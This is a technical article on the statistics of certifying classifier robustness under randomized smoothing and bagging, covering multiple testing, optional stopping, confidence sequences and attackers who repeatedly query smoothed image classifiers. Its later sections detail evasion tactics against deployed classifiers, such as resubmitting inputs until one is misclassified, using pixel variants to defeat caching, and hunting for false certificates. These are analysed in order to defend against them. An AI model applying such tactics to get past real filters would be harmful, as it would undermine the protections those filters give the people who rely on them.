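Bagging trains many models on random subsets of the training data and takes a vote among their predictions. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) prove that this vote resists data poisoning, in which an attacker changes, deletes or inserts training examples. For each test input, their theorem gives a number of altered training examples below which the predicted label stays the same. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, they report a certified accuracy of 91.1 per cent against 100 altered examples.

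The random subsets replace the Gaussian noise. The ideal classifier returns the label that a model trained on a random subset is most likely to predict, and each label's probability is estimated from a finite set of trained models. Training a new set for every test input would take far too much computation, so all test inputs share the same models.

The certificates are then no longer independent, and several may fail together. With 10,000 test inputs and α = 0.001 for each, the average number of false certificates is still at most 10. But this would be true even if one in every 1,000 sets of models produced 10,000 false certificates and the rest produced none.

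If each of e test inputs is certified with failure probability α/e, the union bound keeps the chance of any false certificate at or below α. With 1,000 models and 10,000 test inputs, this correction reduces the lower bound for a unanimous vote from 0.9931 to 0.9840. The certificates become smaller, but the user does not have to train more models.

The list of test inputs must not depend on which subsets were drawn. If new inputs keep arriving, the user can give the i-th one a failure probability of α/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the list gets, but later inputs get very small ones. This split also offers no protection if someone chooses new inputs after studying the models.

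*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker in the same setting, who has to use one poisoned training set against all the predictions. The paper again uses an integer program, this time to compute the largest number of predictions that one such set can change. It also replaces the random subsets with a deterministic assignment based on a hash function, which limits how many models each poisoned example can influence.

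### When a limit on the share is enough

Under family-wise control, one false certificate among two million counts as a complete failure. This is stricter than necessary if each error does only a little harm. A company that uses certificates to decide which images need manual review might accept a few mistakes, as long as most certificates are correct.

Fischer and colleagues describe one relaxation, an error budget. To limit the chance of k or more false certificates to α, the user can test each of N pixels at level kα/N. The expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, and the chance of reaching k is at most that number divided by k, which is α. For a Cityscapes image with a budget of 1 per cent of the pixels, the level for each pixel rises to about 10⁻⁵, and a pixel needs 93 votes out of 100 instead of 98. In their synthetic tests with a million components, allowing even one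 error greatly increased the number of components certified.

Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of issued certificates that are false. Fischer and colleagues loosely describe this as a limit on the expected number of errors. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most jq/m, and certifies the inputs with the j smallest p-values. The false discovery rate is then at most q if the noise is independent for each input.

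This limit loosens as robust inputs become more common. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are robust, half of the certificates issued at α = 0.001 without correction could be false. With q = 0.01 and extremely small p-values for the 10 robust inputs, the limit for 10 certificates is 0.00001, and the expected number of false certificates is about 0.1. If 5,000 inputs are robust, the limit rises to about 0.005, which is less strict than an uncorrected test at 0.001.

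When inputs share noise, as pixels do, the procedure may need its own correction. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the procedure valid under any dependence. For 2.1 million pixels, this sum is about 15, far smaller than Bonferroni's factor of 2.1 million.

Fischer and colleagues regard control of the false discovery rate as a weaker guarantee than certified robustness, so they do not pursue it. Their objection is strongest when an attacker can choose which input to attack. If 1 per cent of 5,000 certificates are false, 50 inputs may be open to attack, and the 4,950 correct certificates do not hinder an attacker who can find one of those 50.

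## Certifiers who sample again or stop early

The failure probability α applies to one run of CERTIFY, with the number of samples fixed beforehand. A certifier who runs it several times on the same image and keeps the best result has several chances of error, as does one who certifies several images. The corrections are similar, but readers find it harder to tell when one is needed, because a published certificate usually doesn't show how many runs came before it.

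### Running CERTIFY again

Suppose a company wants to certify an image at a chosen radius, but the image falls just short of it, so each run gives a false certificate with probability 0.001 and otherwise gives none. If the company tries up to N times, with new noise each time, it obtains a false certificate with probability 1 − 0.999^N, the same formula as for N separate images. This probability passes one half at 693 runs, which take about 21 hours at the 110 seconds per ImageNet image that Cohen and colleagues reported. With 1,000 copies per run instead of 100,000, the 693 runs would take about 13 minutes.

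Retries mainly help produce a false certificate when an image's top-class probability is very close to the threshold. For a target radius of σ, the threshold is 0.8413, and even an image with a top-class probability of 0.84 would need about 62,000 runs of 100,000 copies each for a 50% chance of a false certificate.

Trying several seeds has the same effect, since each seed draws new noise. A researcher who certifies a test set of m images with 10 seeds and publishes the results from the seed with the highest certified accuracy can expect up to 10αm false certificates instead of αm. Repetition does no harm if the results don't affect whether the certifier repeats or which run they keep. A certifier whose computer crashes halfway can start again, and one who always runs CERTIFY twice and reports the second run still has a failure probability of α.

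A certifier can also smooth the same image at several noise levels, such as σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and keep the largest radius. Running each level at α/3 corrects for the three chances of sampling error. But each noise level has its own smoothed classifier, and a certificate computed at σ = 1.0 covers only the classifier with that noise. If the system picks the best noise level separately for each input, it may pick 0.25 for the perturbed image, and the certificate then doesn't apply to its answer. For the certificate to hold, the system has to use σ = 1.0 for every input within the certified radius.

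### Adding samples until the bound passes

The certifier may also keep the votes it has and add more until the bound is high enough, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose the guessed class has a true probability of exactly one half, which justifies no radius, and the certifier recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 after every copy. The bound can first exceed one half after 10 copies, if all 10 vote for the class. This has probability 0.00098. The bound can also exceed one half with 13 votes out of 14 or 16 out of 18, and sequences that first pass at these points add 0.00061 and 0.00032. The chance of a false certificate within 18 copies is therefore 0.0019, almost twice α, and it keeps growing with more copies. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray from their expected value, implies that the bound will eventually exceed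 one half with probability 1.

Checking the bound less often raises the failure probability less. Suppose a certifier draws 100,000 copies and, if that fails to certify the input, adds another 100,000 and computes the bound from all 200,000. The failure probability at the threshold is then about 0.0018. This is slightly below the 0.002 for two separate runs, because the second count includes the votes from the first.

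*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, describes the same mistake in a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the results first look good. Voráček points out that a smoothing certifier with a fixed sample size may draw 100,000 copies of an image when 10 would have shown that it cannot be certified. If 100,000 turn out to be too few, the certifier has already used all of α and cannot run another test.

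### Stages fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which sets a maximum number of attempts, s, and runs each at level α/s. The total failure probability then stays at or below α, whatever the certifier does after each result. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses this split to save samples. Its procedure, CERTIFYADP, needs a target radius r chosen beforehand. With four stages, it works as follows.

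1. Guess the top class from a small batch, as in CERTIFY.
2. Draw 100 fresh copies and compute a lower bound on the probability of the guessed class at level α/4. If the bound is high enough for r, return the class and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound at level β/3. If even this is too low for r, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000. If the last stage does not reach r either, abstain.

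Here β limits the chance of giving up too early on an image that could have been certified. Such an error leaves the image uncertified but never creates a false certificate, so β does not add to α.

For a target radius of σ, with α = β = 0.001, the first stage certifies an image with 96 or more votes out of 100 and gives up on one with 70 or fewer. Only images with 71 to 95 votes go on to the next stage. Without the split, 95 votes would be enough to certify an image.

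The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for the stricter level. When all votes agree, the lower bound is (α/s)^(1/n), and keeping CERTIFY's largest possible radius requires 1 + ln s / ln(1/α) times as many copies. For four stages this factor is 1.20.

Horváth and colleagues tested the procedure on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25. At radius 0.25, with a conventionally trained network, 75 per cent of the images finished in the first stage and 3 per cent reached the last. The average number of copies was about a twentieth of the usual 100,000, but at radius 0.75 it was about a sixth. That radius is 3σ, and even unanimous votes in the first two stages can certify at most 1.41σ and 2.40σ, so the procedure can stop at those stages only by abstaining. The paper's headline figure, a 55-fold saving, comes from an ensemble of ten networks at the smaller radius.

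### Sample sizes from a pilot draw

A certifier who wants the largest radius possible, rather than a yes or no at a fixed radius, can choose the sample size from a small pilot draw. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, start from the fact that extra copies add much more to the radius when the top-class probability is near 1. In their example, two images with top-class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get 50,000 copies each. Moving 15,000 copies from the first image to the second lowers the first image's radius by about 0.002 and raises the second's by about 0.003.

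Their method first prepares a table. For each possible top-class probability, the table lists the smallest sample size that keeps the expected radius within a chosen distance, such as 0.05, of the radius from 100,000 copies. To certify an image, the method uses the pilot votes to compute a two-sided confidence interval for the top-class probability, looks up both ends in the table, and uses the larger of the two sample sizes.

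On ImageNet with σ = 1.0 and a permitted loss of 0.05, the method used an average of 25,987 copies per image and certified the test images in 250 minutes instead of 962. The average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, was 0.958, and the largest loss on any image was 0.05. When every image got 26,000 copies, the average radius was 0.917 and the largest loss was 0.35.

Choosing the sample size from a pilot draw is safe if the certifier then computes the bound from new copies only. The class and the sample size are then fixed before the count begins, so the proof for CERTIFY applies. The algorithm published by Chen and colleagues instead adds copies to the pilot until it reaches the chosen size, then computes the bound at level α from all the votes, including those that determined the size. It also takes the class with the most votes in the combined count, which by itself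 can double the failure probability. The effect of choosing the sample size from votes that are also counted is probably small when the pilot is a small part of the total, but the usual proof doesn't cover it. Leaving the pilot votes out of the count would restore the guarantee and require a few extra copies.

The same caution applies to a comparison method in *RRISE* that stops sampling adaptively and then computes the radius from a Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound is valid if it uses fresh copies or a confidence level adjusted for the stopping rule, but not if it is an ordinary bound computed from the copies that triggered the stop.

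### Confidence sequences

With a confidence sequence, the certifier does not need to plan the stages. The sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value. So the certifier may check the interval at any time and stop for any reason.

Voráček gives two constructions. One uses the union bound over an endless series of tests, and the difficulty is to divide α among them without making each test too strict. His solution is to compute a new interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2^k copies, the interval may fail with probability

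α / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first K levels sum to α(1 − 1/(K + 1)). This total approaches α as K grows but never exceeds it.

| k | Copies | Level at α = 0.001 | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00017 | 0.00067 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.000083 | 0.00075 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000091 | 0.00091 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 0.0000033 | 0.00094 |

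When the number of copies drawn is between two powers of two, the certifier keeps the last interval it computed. That interval is based on at least half of the copies drawn so far, so it is at most about 1.4 times as wide as one based on all of them.

Testing after every copy would reduce the radius much more than the doubling schedule does. If all 131,072 votes agree, a certifier who fixed that number in advance gets a radius of 3.88σ, and one who uses the doubling schedule gets 3.73σ. One who tested after every copy, at level α/(t(t + 1)) for copy t, would get 3.50σ. Voráček proves that the width of his intervals shrinks at the best possible rate for a confidence sequence, up to a constant factor.

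The schedule in the theorem is simple, but it wastes three-quarters of α on the tests at 2, 4 and 8 copies, where even unanimous votes cannot give a certificate with ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds. In his experiments, Voráček therefore tests each time the number of copies has grown by 10 per cent, and allows the k-th test to fail with probability 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). These probabilities also add up to α but decline more slowly.

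### Betting against a candidate value

Voráček's other construction uses an imaginary betting game to test each candidate value p for the true probability. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets everything they have on each copy, putting a share q on a vote for the guessed class and the rest on a vote against it. A correct bet pays 1/p times the stake on a vote for the class and 1/(1 − p) times the stake on a vote against. Each vote for the class therefore multiplies the bettor's money by q/p, and each vote against multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

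If p is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

so the game is fair, whatever q the bettor chooses before each vote. Ville's inequality states that in a fair game where wealth can't become negative, a bettor who starts with 1 ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The certifier therefore rejects p as soon as the wealth in its game reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. It can check after every vote, because the inequality covers the whole course of the game. Although there is a game for every p, no correction for their number is needed, since an error occurs only if the bettor gets rich in the single game where p is the true value.

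The bettor has to learn q from the votes. After H votes in favour among t copies, Voráček sets q = (H + ½)/(t + 1), which is close to the observed share but never 0 or 1, so no single vote can bankrupt the bettor. The bettor uses the same q in every game. The values of p not yet rejected always form an interval, so a computer can find its two ends by binary search without playing each game separately.

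A bettor against p = ½ who sees only votes in favour has 660 units after 12 copies and 1,270 after 13, so the certifier can reject p = ½ at the thirteenth. If the number of copies were fixed in advance, 10 unanimous votes would be enough. The certifier needs the other three so that it can stop at any time. For a target radius of σ, it needs 55 unanimous votes with that option and 40 without it.

Once the wealth has reached 1/α, the candidate value stays rejected even if later losses reduce the wealth. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* demonstrates this rule with a process that passes the threshold at its fourteenth observation and then has 340 failures in a row, and warns that some software wrongly recomputes the certificate from the current wealth. In smoothing, the true probability never changes, so such a reversal would be a sign that something may be wrong. If the intervals in a confidence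 sequence no longer share any value, at least one of them misses the true probability. The certifier should then withdraw the certificate, which can't raise the failure probability.

Because all the lower bounds hold simultaneously, the certifier doesn't have to choose the radius in advance either. The lower bound at the time sampling stops gives a valid radius. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a related betting method for control systems and limits the chance of any false certificate across a list of candidate safety margins.

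However, the guessed class must still stay the same throughout. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows how to remove this restriction for majority votes among a language model's answers. Each answer has its own betting game, whose winning threshold depends on the order in which the answers first appeared. The leading answer can then change without invalidating the test, and the chance of ever certifying an answer other than the most probable one stays below α.

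### How many samples this saves

Voráček compared both constructions with the staged method of Horváth and colleagues. The task was to decide whether CIFAR-10 images are certifiably robust at a given radius, with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. He trained the network twice and repeated the comparison. The table gives the average number of copies per image.

| Radius | Network | Staged | Union bound | Betting |
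|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 0.5 | retrained | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | first | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 1.25 | retrained | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | first | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 2.0 | retrained | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Both confidence sequences needed fewer copies in every case. They also needed about 10 to 67 per cent fewer with uniform noise and perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Voráček doesn't state the value of α for these comparisons, and he didn't include a fixed size of 100,000, which would have used far more copies than any method in the table.

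The savings depend heavily on the network. At radius 0.5, retraining the network quadrupled the number of copies the betting method needed, a larger change than any difference between the methods. An image needs more copies the closer it is to the threshold, so the average depends on how many images lie close. For a target radius of σ, an image whose top-class probability is 0.01 above the threshold needs roughly 20,000 copies, and one 0.001 above it needs around 2 million. In practice the certifier has to set a limit and abstain on images that reach it, which does not affect the guarantee.

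In another experiment, Voráček kept sampling until a two-sided 99.9 per cent confidence interval was narrower than a chosen width. For a width of 0.02, the two sequences needed 49,198 and 47,215 copies on average over 500 images, and the staged method needed 94,900. For 0.01, the sequences needed just under 200,000 and the staged method 768,560. A certifier who wants a precise radius for every image may therefore need more than the customary 100,000 copies, since stopping early reduces the number of copies mainly when a rough estimate is enough.

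### Confidence sequences for soft outputs

*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) applies a confidence sequence to a network's class probabilities instead of its votes. For each noisy copy of the input, the method subtracts the highest probability among the other classes from that of the top class, then bounds the average of these differences. This requires one interval instead of one per class. It is also safe because the average of the highest rival probabilities is at least as large as the highest average probability of any one rival class, so the method can only understate the top class's lead.

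On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 15.7 to 17.3 per cent with 100 copies and from 32.2 to 32.9 per cent with 500 copies. Both figures in each pair use a confidence sequence, so the gain comes from replacing many intervals with one. Liang used only fixed sizes of 100, 300 and 500 copies, so the experiments don't show how much early stopping would save.

He reports larger gains for a version that applies Φ⁻¹ to each copy's probabilities before averaging, such as a rise from 25.9 to 34.7 per cent at radius 0.9 with 100 copies. These gains need more caution because the formula for the radius applies Φ⁻¹ after averaging, and changing the order can give a larger value. Suppose a two-class network gives the top class a probability of 0.999 on three-quarters of the copies and 0.001 on the rest. The average probability is 0.7495, for which Φ⁻¹ is 0.67, but averaging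 Φ⁻¹ over the copies gives 1.55. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series that gives smaller values, but in this example two terms already give 0.79, which is still above 0.67. A radius computed this way can be too large even with unlimited samples, so α would not limit the error.

### What a reader can check

A reader should check that a published certificate states the number of copies, the seed and the stopping rule, and gives evidence that the certifier fixed all three before drawing any noise. A fixed-size method should state one number for the counting batch. An adaptive method should state either the levels of the individual tests, which must add up to at most α, or the threshold 1/α if it uses a betting game. If the paper gives an adaptive rule but computes the final bound at the full α from the same votes, the stated failure probability is too low.

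A reader can recompute every radius from published vote counts and reproduce the run from a published seed. But a published seed doesn't show that the certifier tried no other seeds. A seed announced before the run would be stronger evidence, as would one the certifier could not choose, such as the result of a later public lottery draw.

A reader with access to the model can also test the certificate by running CERTIFY again with new noise. If the claimed radius is too large, the new run will certify a radius that large with probability at most α, however many seeds the certifier tried. A correct certificate may also fail this test. If the top-class probability is 0.99 and the certifier's bound was 0.9890, a new run also using 100,000 noisy copies reaches that bound only about half the time. With 400,000 copies, it would reach the bound about 999 times in 1,000. Like the certifier, the reader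 has to choose the number of copies before starting.

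## Attackers who query again and again

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, but a deployed system can only estimate g's answer. It draws fresh noise for every query and usually uses far fewer noisy copies of the image than CERTIFY does. Each estimate can be wrong, so someone who can send the same image a thousand times has that many chances to get an error.

### The error on one query

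Suppose CERTIFY has returned a class c and a radius R for an image x. An attacker then picks a perturbation δ shorter than R, and the system runs PREDICT on x + δ. If PREDICT returns a class other than c, either the certificate was false or PREDICT returned something other than g(x + δ). Each has probability at most α, so

Pr[ ‖δ‖ < R, and PREDICT returns a class other than c ] ≤ 2α

which is 0.002 at the usual setting. The bound doesn't require the two errors to be independent. The attacker may study the certificate, and even the noise behind it, before choosing δ, but has to choose δ before PREDICT draws its own noise. Abstentions do not count as errors here.

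PREDICT's share of the bound rests on a theorem of Hung and Fithian, which Cohen and colleagues state slightly too strongly. They write in their proof that when a wrong class leads the vote, the chance that PREDICT returns it is "exactly" α. Hung and Fithian prove an exact level only for a test that uses extra randomness at its threshold, and PREDICT does not. With 100 votes for two classes, a split of 67 to 33 has a p-value of 0.0009 and a split of 66 to 34 has 0.0018, so no split has a p-value of exactly α = 0.001. An exact level is also a maximum, reached when the leading classes are equally probable. If g's class has a probability of 0.63 and a single rival has the rest, the rival rarely leads, and when it does, PREDICT returns it about 3 times in 10 million. The correct wording is "at most α", which is enough for PREDICT's guarantee.

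The theorem also gives a smaller bound. PREDICT can return a wrong class only if that class leads, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most α times the chance that the best class fails to lead. With k classes, Hung and Fithian show that this is at most α(1 − 1/k). Inside a correct certified radius, class c has more than half of the probability and fails to lead at most half the time, however many classes there are. The probability of a wrong answer there is therefore at most α/2, which lowers the combined bound from 2α to 1.5α.

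The certificate was drawn once and is either true or false, so it adds α to the bound on the failure probability only once, while each query to PREDICT adds at most α/2. For 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is at most about 39 per cent. An attacker who adapts each query to earlier answers cannot exceed this bound, because each query still uses new noise.

### Where the errors are

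An attacker only gets near these limits at the edge of the certified radius. The proof behind the radius also bounds the vote share inside it. At distance d from the certified input, f returns class c on a noisy copy with probability at least

Φ((R − d)/σ)

An input with R = 2.33σ has a lower bound of 0.99 on its top-class probability. At d = σ, the vote share of that class is still at least Φ(1.33), or 0.91. A plain majority of 100 votes can go wrong there only if at least half of them go against that class, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. An attacker who sent a billion queries a second for a century would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a wrong answer.

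The table gives the worst case at several distances, with 100 votes, α = 0.001 and all other votes going to one rival.

| Distance from x | Vote share, at least | Plain majority wrong | PREDICT wrong | PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.91 | 10⁻²⁵ | below 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1.5σ | 0.80 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |
| 2σ | 0.63 | 0.4% | 10⁻⁹ | 77% |
| 2.2σ | 0.55 | 15% | 0.0006% | 99% |
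| just under 2.33σ | 0.50 | 50% | 0.04% | 99.9% |

Near the edge, a system that returns the class with the most votes may be wrong almost half the time, even though the certificate is correct. PREDICT keeps wrong answers rare there by abstaining on nearly every query.

This protection depends on what the system does after an abstention. If a filter lets a file through whenever the classifier abstains, the attacker only has to cause an abstention. Rerunning PREDICT until it answers is also unsafe. At the very edge, PREDICT answers about once in 1,100 runs, and half of those answers are wrong. At 2.3σ, where the vote share is at least 0.512, up to 15 per cent of the answers are wrong. As with certificates, α does not limit the share of answers that are wrong.

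### One wrong answer, or the same one every time

Some attackers need to succeed only once. A spammer can resend a message until the filter passes it. Other attackers need the error to last. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign needs a car to misread the sign in one camera frame after another, because a driver would hardly notice one misread frame among fifty correct ones.

If each query returns a correct answer or an abstention with probability p, an attacker who needs one wrong answer succeeds within N identical queries with probability 1 − pᴺ. Against PREDICT at the edge, this probability passes one half after about 1,600 queries, which take four minutes at the 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction that Cohen and colleagues measured. Against a plain majority vote at the edge, the attacker needs two queries on average.

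A lasting error is much harder to get, because the attacker has to find an input where g itself is wrong, and a correct certificate rules that out within the radius. There, the wrong classes together have less than half of the probability, so no wrong class can win most of the votes in the long run. Against PREDICT, the chance that two successive queries both return a wrong answer is at most about 2 in 10 million. A plain majority vote is weaker, since an attacker at the edge of the radius gets three wrong answers in a row about one time in eight, but pooling the votes from many queries will still eventually put the right class ahead.

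Attackers can also repeat queries to filter out unreliable answers. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who sends probes to a classifier and then builds attacks from the ones it accepts. When the classifier answered partly at random, its answers misled a naive attacker. An attacker who sent each probe several times and discarded those with inconsistent answers raised the measure of effective attacks by 16.7 per cent. The simulated classifier did not use smoothing, but the same filtering would work on a smoothed one. Inconsistent answers would reveal which inputs lie close to a tie and are therefore worth sending again.

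### An experiment with repeated queries

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) tests smoothing against an attacker who resubmits the same input until the model misclassifies it. The paper calls this threat the Nag Factor. The attacker needs only the class returned for each query, with no optimisation and no access to the model's internals.

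They ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results, and divided them into groups of n. The most common class in each group served as one prediction, so n = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per image. They used the share of wrong predictions to estimate the error rate on one query, then calculated how often all N queries would return the correct class. For comparison, they used a version of smoothing that resets the seed before every prediction, so the same image always gets the same answer.

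The accuracy of the fixed version stayed level as N grew, while that of ordinary smoothing fell below it for every n tested, including 100. Ordinary smoothing must lose accuracy because pᴺ, the chance of answering all N queries correctly, shrinks as N grows whenever p is below 1. If each query has a 99 per cent chance of a correct answer, only 37 per cent of such images are classified correctly on every one of 100 queries.

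How far the accuracy falls depends strongly on n, the number of votes per query. If f returns the right class for 80 per cent of an image's noisy copies, ten queries with n = 1 produce at least one error with probability 0.89. With n = 100, a query gives a wrong answer only about once in 60 billion times. At 100 votes, repeated queries therefore threaten only images whose votes are nearly tied.

We can estimate how many images that is from the results of Cohen and colleagues. When the number of votes rose from 100 to 10,000, PREDICT's abstentions on ImageNet fell by 11 percentage points. Of those, 4 became correct answers and 7 became wrong ones, because g had misclassified most of the images that 100 votes could not settle. So if an attacker resent ordinary images to a plain majority vote, mainly about 4 per cent of them would be at risk. The proportion could differ on CIFAR-10.

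The experiment by Lucas and colleagues is limited evidence about PREDICT inside a certified radius, for three reasons. The images were unperturbed, so it did not test an attacker who first moves an image towards the edge, which would make the losses larger. The predictions were plain majority votes, and abstaining would have prevented most of the errors. Finally, with only 1,000 predictions per image, an image with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually look immune, although 10,000 queries would produce at least one error with probability 0.63.

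On average over the choice of seed, a randomized classifier is more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than its fixed counterpart. Lucas and colleagues also claim that this is always true, but it can be false for a single image, because a fixed version with an unlucky draw is wrong on every query.

### Attacks on g itself

When Cohen and colleagues checked PREDICT's answers on ordinary images against answers from 100,000 votes, the share that differed rounded to 0 per cent, whether PREDICT used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 votes. Any rate below 0.5 per cent would round to zero, so the comparison is too coarse to test a limit of 0.1 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that the rate is much lower than that limit. About 1 per cent of the images were so close to a tie that even 10,000 votes did not settle them. If each had the maximum error of 0.04 per cent at 100 votes, they would contribute about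 4 wrong answers per million queries. An attacker who sent only such images would get about 400 per million.

The gradient attack that Cohen and colleagues ran outside the certified radius looks instead for a perturbation that changes g, which would make the error last. One attack needs 20,000 gradient computations and full access to the network, whereas resubmitting an image needs neither. The attack takes 20 steps of 0.1 each, so it can move the image by at most 2.0. The certificates in this test used α = 0.01 instead of 0.001, which allows a radius of at most 0.98 with 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25. The 20 steps are therefore just enough to reach twice the largest possible radius, and a longer attack might have succeeded more often.

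Lucas and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on ordinary smoothing and on their fixed-noise version. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, the two were equally hard to fool. They conclude that smoothing is robust in practice because it averages over many copies, and that changing the noise between queries adds no protection against this attack.

### Lucky draws that look like counterexamples

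Randomness can also mislead a researcher who attacks a smoothed classifier to test its certificates. If an attack finds a point inside the certified radius where the system returns a different class, the certificate may be false, or the vote may have returned the wrong class by chance.

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) raise this objection to an attack by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, who had reported false certificates caused by floating-point rounding errors. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suggest two possible reasons. The attack seemed to treat a majority vote as proof that g had changed its answer, without requiring a clear gap between the classes. It also refined the perturbation step by step and evaluated the classifier each time, so it had many chances of a lucky vote.

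The two problems make each other worse. Suppose an attack tries 20 points inside a correct radius, and the right class has a vote share of 0.55 at each. A majority of 100 votes is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so the attack will find at least one false counterexample with probability 0.96. Replacing the majority vote with PREDICT reduces the error at each point, but an attack that tries 1,000 points at the edge would still find a false counterexample about 35 per cent of the time.

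The remedy is to search with one set of votes and test with another, as CERTIFY does for its guessed class. The researcher can try as many perturbations as they like, settle on one, and then draw new noise for a single test at level α. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α, however long the search was. If the right class had a share of 0.49 and one rival had 0.51, a test with 100,000 new noisy copies would confirm the counterexample about 999 times in 1,000.

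A confirmed counterexample shows that the certificate was false but not why. The cause may be an unlucky draw in CERTIFY or a fault in the arithmetic or the code. An unlucky draw is quite possible if the researcher attacked thousands of certified images. Running CERTIFY again on the same image distinguishes the two, because an unlucky draw would rarely recur, while a fault would probably produce the same false radius again. Despite their objection, Voráček and Hein do not defend ordinary implementations. They construct their own classifiers for which rounding makes certificates false, and they note that if the earlier attack does work, it is one more reason to fix the arithmetic.

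### Many inputs submitted for certification

Some systems run CERTIFY on every input they receive and act only on answers with a radius of at least r. An attacker can submit many inputs to such a system and use one that gets a false certificate. The chance of at least one false certificate in M submissions is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᴹ, the same limit as for a test set of M images, but an attacker can choose inputs much closer to the worst case than ordinary test images.

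Suppose r = σ. The attacker starts from a clean image that g labels correctly and looks for a perturbed version, less than σ away, that the system will accept under a wrong label. Because g labels the clean image correctly, the wrong class has a probability of at most one half there, and at most Φ(d/σ) at distance d. The system accepts that class only if the lower bound on its probability is at least 0.8413, which is Φ(1). With 100,000 copies, an input at almost exactly distance σ can pass with probability 0.001 per submission. At 0.99σ, the probability is around 10⁻⁷, and the attacker would need about 7 million submissions for an even chance, which would take more than 20 years on one graphics card at 110 seconds each.

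The attacker also has to find an input that close to the threshold. To measure a vote share of 0.84 to within 0.0002, they need about 3 million noisy copies, which take about an hour to run on the same card. If the service reports exact radii, they can do this without access to the model, because they can work out the vote count from each radius and the average over about 33 certifications is equally precise. They learn much less from a service that reports only "accepted" or "rejected".

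Someone might instead collect false certificates, perhaps to embarrass the provider or to pass an audit with a product whose true radius is just below the required one. For an input with a true radius of σ, the radius on a false certificate is typically only about 0.001σ too large. The largest error in a million attempts would be about 0.008σ, and at the edge of that certified radius the right class would still have a vote share of about 0.497. PREDICT with 100 votes would return the wrong class there about 0.06 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent at the edge of a correct certificate, so an attacker who wants a wrong prediction would gain little by searching for a false certificate.

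### Remedies

Taking more votes per query makes errors less likely everywhere inside the certified radius except at its edge. With 100 votes, a plain majority is wrong more than 0.1 per cent of the time in a band about 0.38σ wide just inside that edge. With 10,000 votes the band shrinks to 0.04σ, and each hundredfold increase makes it ten times narrower. It never disappears, because the vote share can be arbitrarily close to one half.

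A provider can exclude the band by claiming a radius of R − 0.25σ instead of R, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. The right class then has a vote share of at least 0.599 everywhere in the claimed region. PREDICT with 100 votes returns a wrong class there with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the attacker would need about 23 days instead of four minutes. PREDICT would still abstain on up to 91 per cent of the queries at the edge of the smaller region. With 1,000 votes, abstentions there drop to about 0.1 per cent. Using the smaller radius with 1,000 votes deals with both problems, but each query takes ten times as much computation, and inputs with a radius below 0.25σ lose their certificate.

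Lowering α for each query protects against repeated queries without reducing the radius. At α = 10⁻⁹, PREDICT can answer a million queries with a total chance of at most 0.001 of ever returning a class other than g's. The winning class then needs 81 of 100 votes instead of 67, or about 60 per cent of the votes if PREDICT takes 1,000 samples. The system will abstain more often, but on most inputs the winning class has a larger share of the votes than these thresholds require.

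If the system caches each answer and returns it when the same input comes back, repeating an identical query doesn't help an attacker. But the attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel value by one brightness step. At σ = 0.25, this shifts the vote share by at most 0.006, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 300,000 such variants. Caching can even help an attacker who needs a lasting error. At the edge, trying about 1,600 variants gives an even chance that PREDICT returns a wrong answer to at least one, and the cache will then repeat that answer indefinitely for that variant. Deriving the seed from the input has the same weakness.

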